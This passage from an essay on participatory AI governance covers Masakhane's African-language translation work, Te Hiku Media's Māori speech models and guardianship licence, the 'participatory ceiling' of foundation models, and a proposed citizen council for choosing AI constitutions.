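People can run a project themselves and still see others profit from it. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a group of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who organised online to build machine translation for African languages. Nobody needed qualifications to join. Members voted on the agendas of public meetings, moved between roles as they liked and had ways to object to decisions. They collected and checked the language data themselves, and produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

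Masakhane's members could set the agenda, refuse work they disagreed with and see what happened to their contributions, but their control ended once they shared the results. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies with more data and computing power could profit most from this work and become the accepted authorities on African languages. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that outsiders have already repackaged some of these efforts as commercial assets, but the paper doesn't name a company or product.

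Such use might still help the speakers. A company's translation app could be useful to people who have never heard of Masakhane, and open data lets other African researchers build on the work. People disagree over whether wide use matters more than control. Birhane and colleagues favour caution partly because British administrators in colonial Africa governed through local chiefs and then presented their rule as participation.

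### A speech model under Māori control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in the far north of New Zealand, chose to control its own language technology. It began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes (Te Hiku Media, 2022, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*). In 2013, elders and other native speakers of the Māori language met and passed two resolutions that led the organisation into digital work. It later digitised thousands of hours of recordings, found that transcribing them by hand was too slow and decided to teach computers the language. Birhane and colleagues report that Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech over ten days in 2018. The work led to an automatic transcription tool and a synthetic voice.

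Te Hiku Media considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from. Te Hiku Media doesn't release the data openly because, it argues, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open release, so others would gain more. It handles requests for access according to Māori custom. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, contributors still own what they gave, and the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance.

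One decision shows what this control meant in practice. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, by Leoni, Steven and colleagues at Te Hiku Media (2024), describes a version of their transcription model that lost text whenever a second person started speaking. The team trained a new version that mostly fixed the problem and made fewer errors overall, but the team's language specialists noticed a new fault.

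Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h". The previous model spelt their words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The team held back the new model despite its lower error rate, because it misrepresented the people it was for. The team accepted a different error, confusing *ko* with *kua*, because either word was grammatical in the affected sentences.

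The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English training data had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of speech with many regional accents and over 500 hours of artificial examples that switch between languages. That fixed the spelling, and the team released the model. Over several versions, the share of words the model gets wrong has fallen from 27 to 10 per cent. A developer who looked only at the error rate would probably have released the faulty version.

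The specialists could therefore enforce a standard that was not in any benchmark. But they were staff who had to judge on behalf of five tribes. Te Hiku Media says it is guided by its communities, and nine of the 11 people on its data science project are Indigenous, but 84 per cent of the tribes' members live outside the region. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power. Neither account describes how an ordinary member could overrule the specialists.

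Control of another project is still undecided. According to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a researcher named Keegan has kept a Māori voice model private while he discusses it with three other tribes. He thinks the tribes should be its guardians, rather than his university.

### What does control cost?

Keegan's model runs on computing power that a Wellington company donated for one year. Te Hiku Media has had far more support, including NZ$13 million from New Zealand's ministry for business and innovation for Papa Reo, a platform for building language tools (Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). RNZ puts the funding period at seven years from 2020, which works out at just under NZ$2 million a year. The ministry's page *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* lists another NZ$999,999 over two years from October 2023.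 A community can therefore control its data and still depend on government funding that could end.

It also needed outside experts. Scoop lists a data science firm, academics at Cambridge and Oxford, and the non-profit technology company Mozilla among the partners. According to ITU, the guardianship licence covers all such partnerships, so a community can get outside help without giving up its data. Few communities could repeat this from scratch, because it took three decades of recordings and a staff of engineers. Papa Reo is meant to make it easier. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes its aim as letting smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools and keep their data.

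Participation also takes up people's time. Arnstein mentions elected residents in Providence who attended three to five meetings a week, and a woman who complained that interviewers got paid for surveys while her washing went undone.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that burdens like these are hard to justify. He argues that participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions. He accepts these drawbacks when an institution coerces people, affects their whole lives or binds them into a shared scheme, but he thinks AI adds nothing new of this kind; a court that uses an algorithm, for example, was already coercive.

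Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it. They also think the effects of a system can't be separated from the society around it, since a developer's definition of "fair" determines who benefits. Their reply works well for an algorithm that helps decide a prison sentence or a loan, but less well for a chatbot that people can close, unless a hospital makes patients use it. Maas and Moreno Inglés don't want everyone involved in everything either, and would rely on representatives of the groups affected.

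### Is a general-purpose model too general?

Besides a lack of money, the wide range of uses of the largest models may limit how much power communities can have over them. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that this range creates a "participatory ceiling". They reviewed several ways of involving the public, including ratings, public rulesets and tests by outside experts, and found that most left the important decisions with the developer. In Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, people could vote on principles but not on the training data or whether to release the model.

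They say the ceiling exists because companies have little incentive to share control and because people know most about particular situations. A teacher may struggle to say whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, but she could say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom.

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two layers above the general model, or "foundation". The "subfloor" serves a whole field, such as health care, and a non-profit organisation, union or local government might own it. The "surface" is a single application.

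One of their examples is software that listens to a doctor's appointment and writes the notes. At the subfloor, patients' organisations would pool recordings of different dialects and accents, adapt a shared speech model and decide which errors to check for. At the surface, patients and staff at a clinic would decide whether to use the software at all. People could then refuse a system without having to stop a company from building the underlying model, and clinics would not each have to repeat the same checks.

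Groups in the middle layer could also put pressure on the companies responsible for the foundation. A single journalist has little chance of changing how a company uses copyrighted articles, but a union could negotiate a licence for all its members.

These examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. CIP's move towards community rules for systems that individuals can't change gives the idea some support. But an adapted model inherits faults from the model it is built on. Many people also use general chatbots directly, so parents who ask one at home whether their deaf baby is disabled will get the company's default answer, whatever a patients' organisation has agreed with the local hospital. Suresh and colleagues accept that participation in the foundation should continue, and argue only that it isn't enough.

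### What developers can't easily give away

Speed is one of the better reasons for companies to keep control. Some update their models every few months, and recruiting and briefing an assembly could easily take that long.

Safety can require knowledge that participants don't have. Mushkani and colleagues, who want citizens to have far more power over AI, accept that in fields such as health care and aviation, communities should set the aims while specialists handle technical details. Suresh and colleagues also respect developers' expertise, but object that this expertise lets developers decide what everyone else's systems will be built on.

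Legal duties also limit what a company can promise. It can't follow a rule that breaks the law, however many people voted for it, and Suresh and colleagues point out that firms exist mainly to protect shareholders' interests. Working with campaigners can expose a company to criticism or regulation. But Suresh and colleagues add that large technology firms have often denied liability for how people use their products, and that a firm without liability has less reason to work with the people its products might harm. Stronger liability might make companies more cautious about handing over decisions but more eager to hear about problems.

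Trade secrets, and the risk that some information about a model's weaknesses could help attackers, may also justify withholding test results or training data. They don't justify leaving participants to guess what happened to their suggestions, because a company can list the proposals it rejected and give its reasons without revealing how it trained the model. OpenAI did this for a few proposals in 2025. Of the four powers in the table, developers would give up the least by letting people see what happened and the most by letting them enforce the result.

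### Making the result binding

Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation needs legal force and should include the possibility of refusing a system before anyone builds it. They suggest new regulation, outside audits and other forms of ownership. Mushkani and colleagues propose local AI councils that would start as advisers and might gain the power to decide. They also propose data trusts to manage a community's data on its behalf. They acknowledge the objections that local bodies may lack expertise, create different rules in different places or favour local prejudices. In response, they suggest combining local decisions with broad national standards.

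Birhane and colleagues make a different argument for involving public institutions. In a democracy, citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account, but a company's invitation to a workshop doesn't give people that right. They argue that participation organised by a private company can't replace democratic politics on matters such as law enforcement.

One detailed proposal tries to connect citizens directly to a model's rules. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI models. The federal government would make adherence to one of them a condition of its AI contracts. The process would work as follows:

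1. Council members spend three months learning about AI and constitutions, then serve for two years. Experts from government and industry prepare the training material, probably with a central role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body.
2. AI companies, a few research organisations and members of the public submit constitutions. A public submission needs at least 100,000 signatures.
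3. CAISI analyses the submissions for gaps and risks, but does not choose between them.
4. The council selects three constitutions, which remain in force for two years. If a new AI capability makes one inadequate, CAISI can reconvene the council and suggest amendments.
5. The next council keeps, amends or replaces them.

Companies could ignore the council and give up the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks businesses and other buyers might come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The plan is attractive because it gives a public decision financial consequences without forcing any company to change every model it sells. Council members would also have far more time to learn than the people who voted on Anthropic's public constitution. Frazier argues that private companies now choose the values of models that government agencies use, with almost no public oversight,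 and that this could turn people against AI altogether. He admits that the plan may have "fatal flaws" in its details.

The council would have limited control over the agenda because it would choose among constitutions written by others, and most of these could come from the companies whose power it is supposed to check. If a company submitted its existing constitution and the council picked it, that company could qualify without changing anything. The public could also submit constitutions, but collecting the required 100,000 signatures would be much easier for a large campaign than for a small community.

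Enforcement would also depend on checking whether a model follows its constitution. Frazier is confident that constitutions work, but grader models are an unreliable way to check. A company could meet the standard on paper while its model behaved differently. If too few companies wanted federal contracts enough to adopt an unpopular constitution, the government might weaken the standard to keep its suppliers.

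A random council would be a cross-section of the public, so it might include few or none of the people most at risk. If 2 per cent of the population were Deaf signers, a purely random council of 100 would have about a 13 per cent chance of including none. Reserving seats for particular groups would help, as would hearings where affected people could question the people who wrote the submissions. Letting the council reject every submission, or send one back with changes, would give it more control over the agenda without asking 100 newcomers to write a constitution from scratch.
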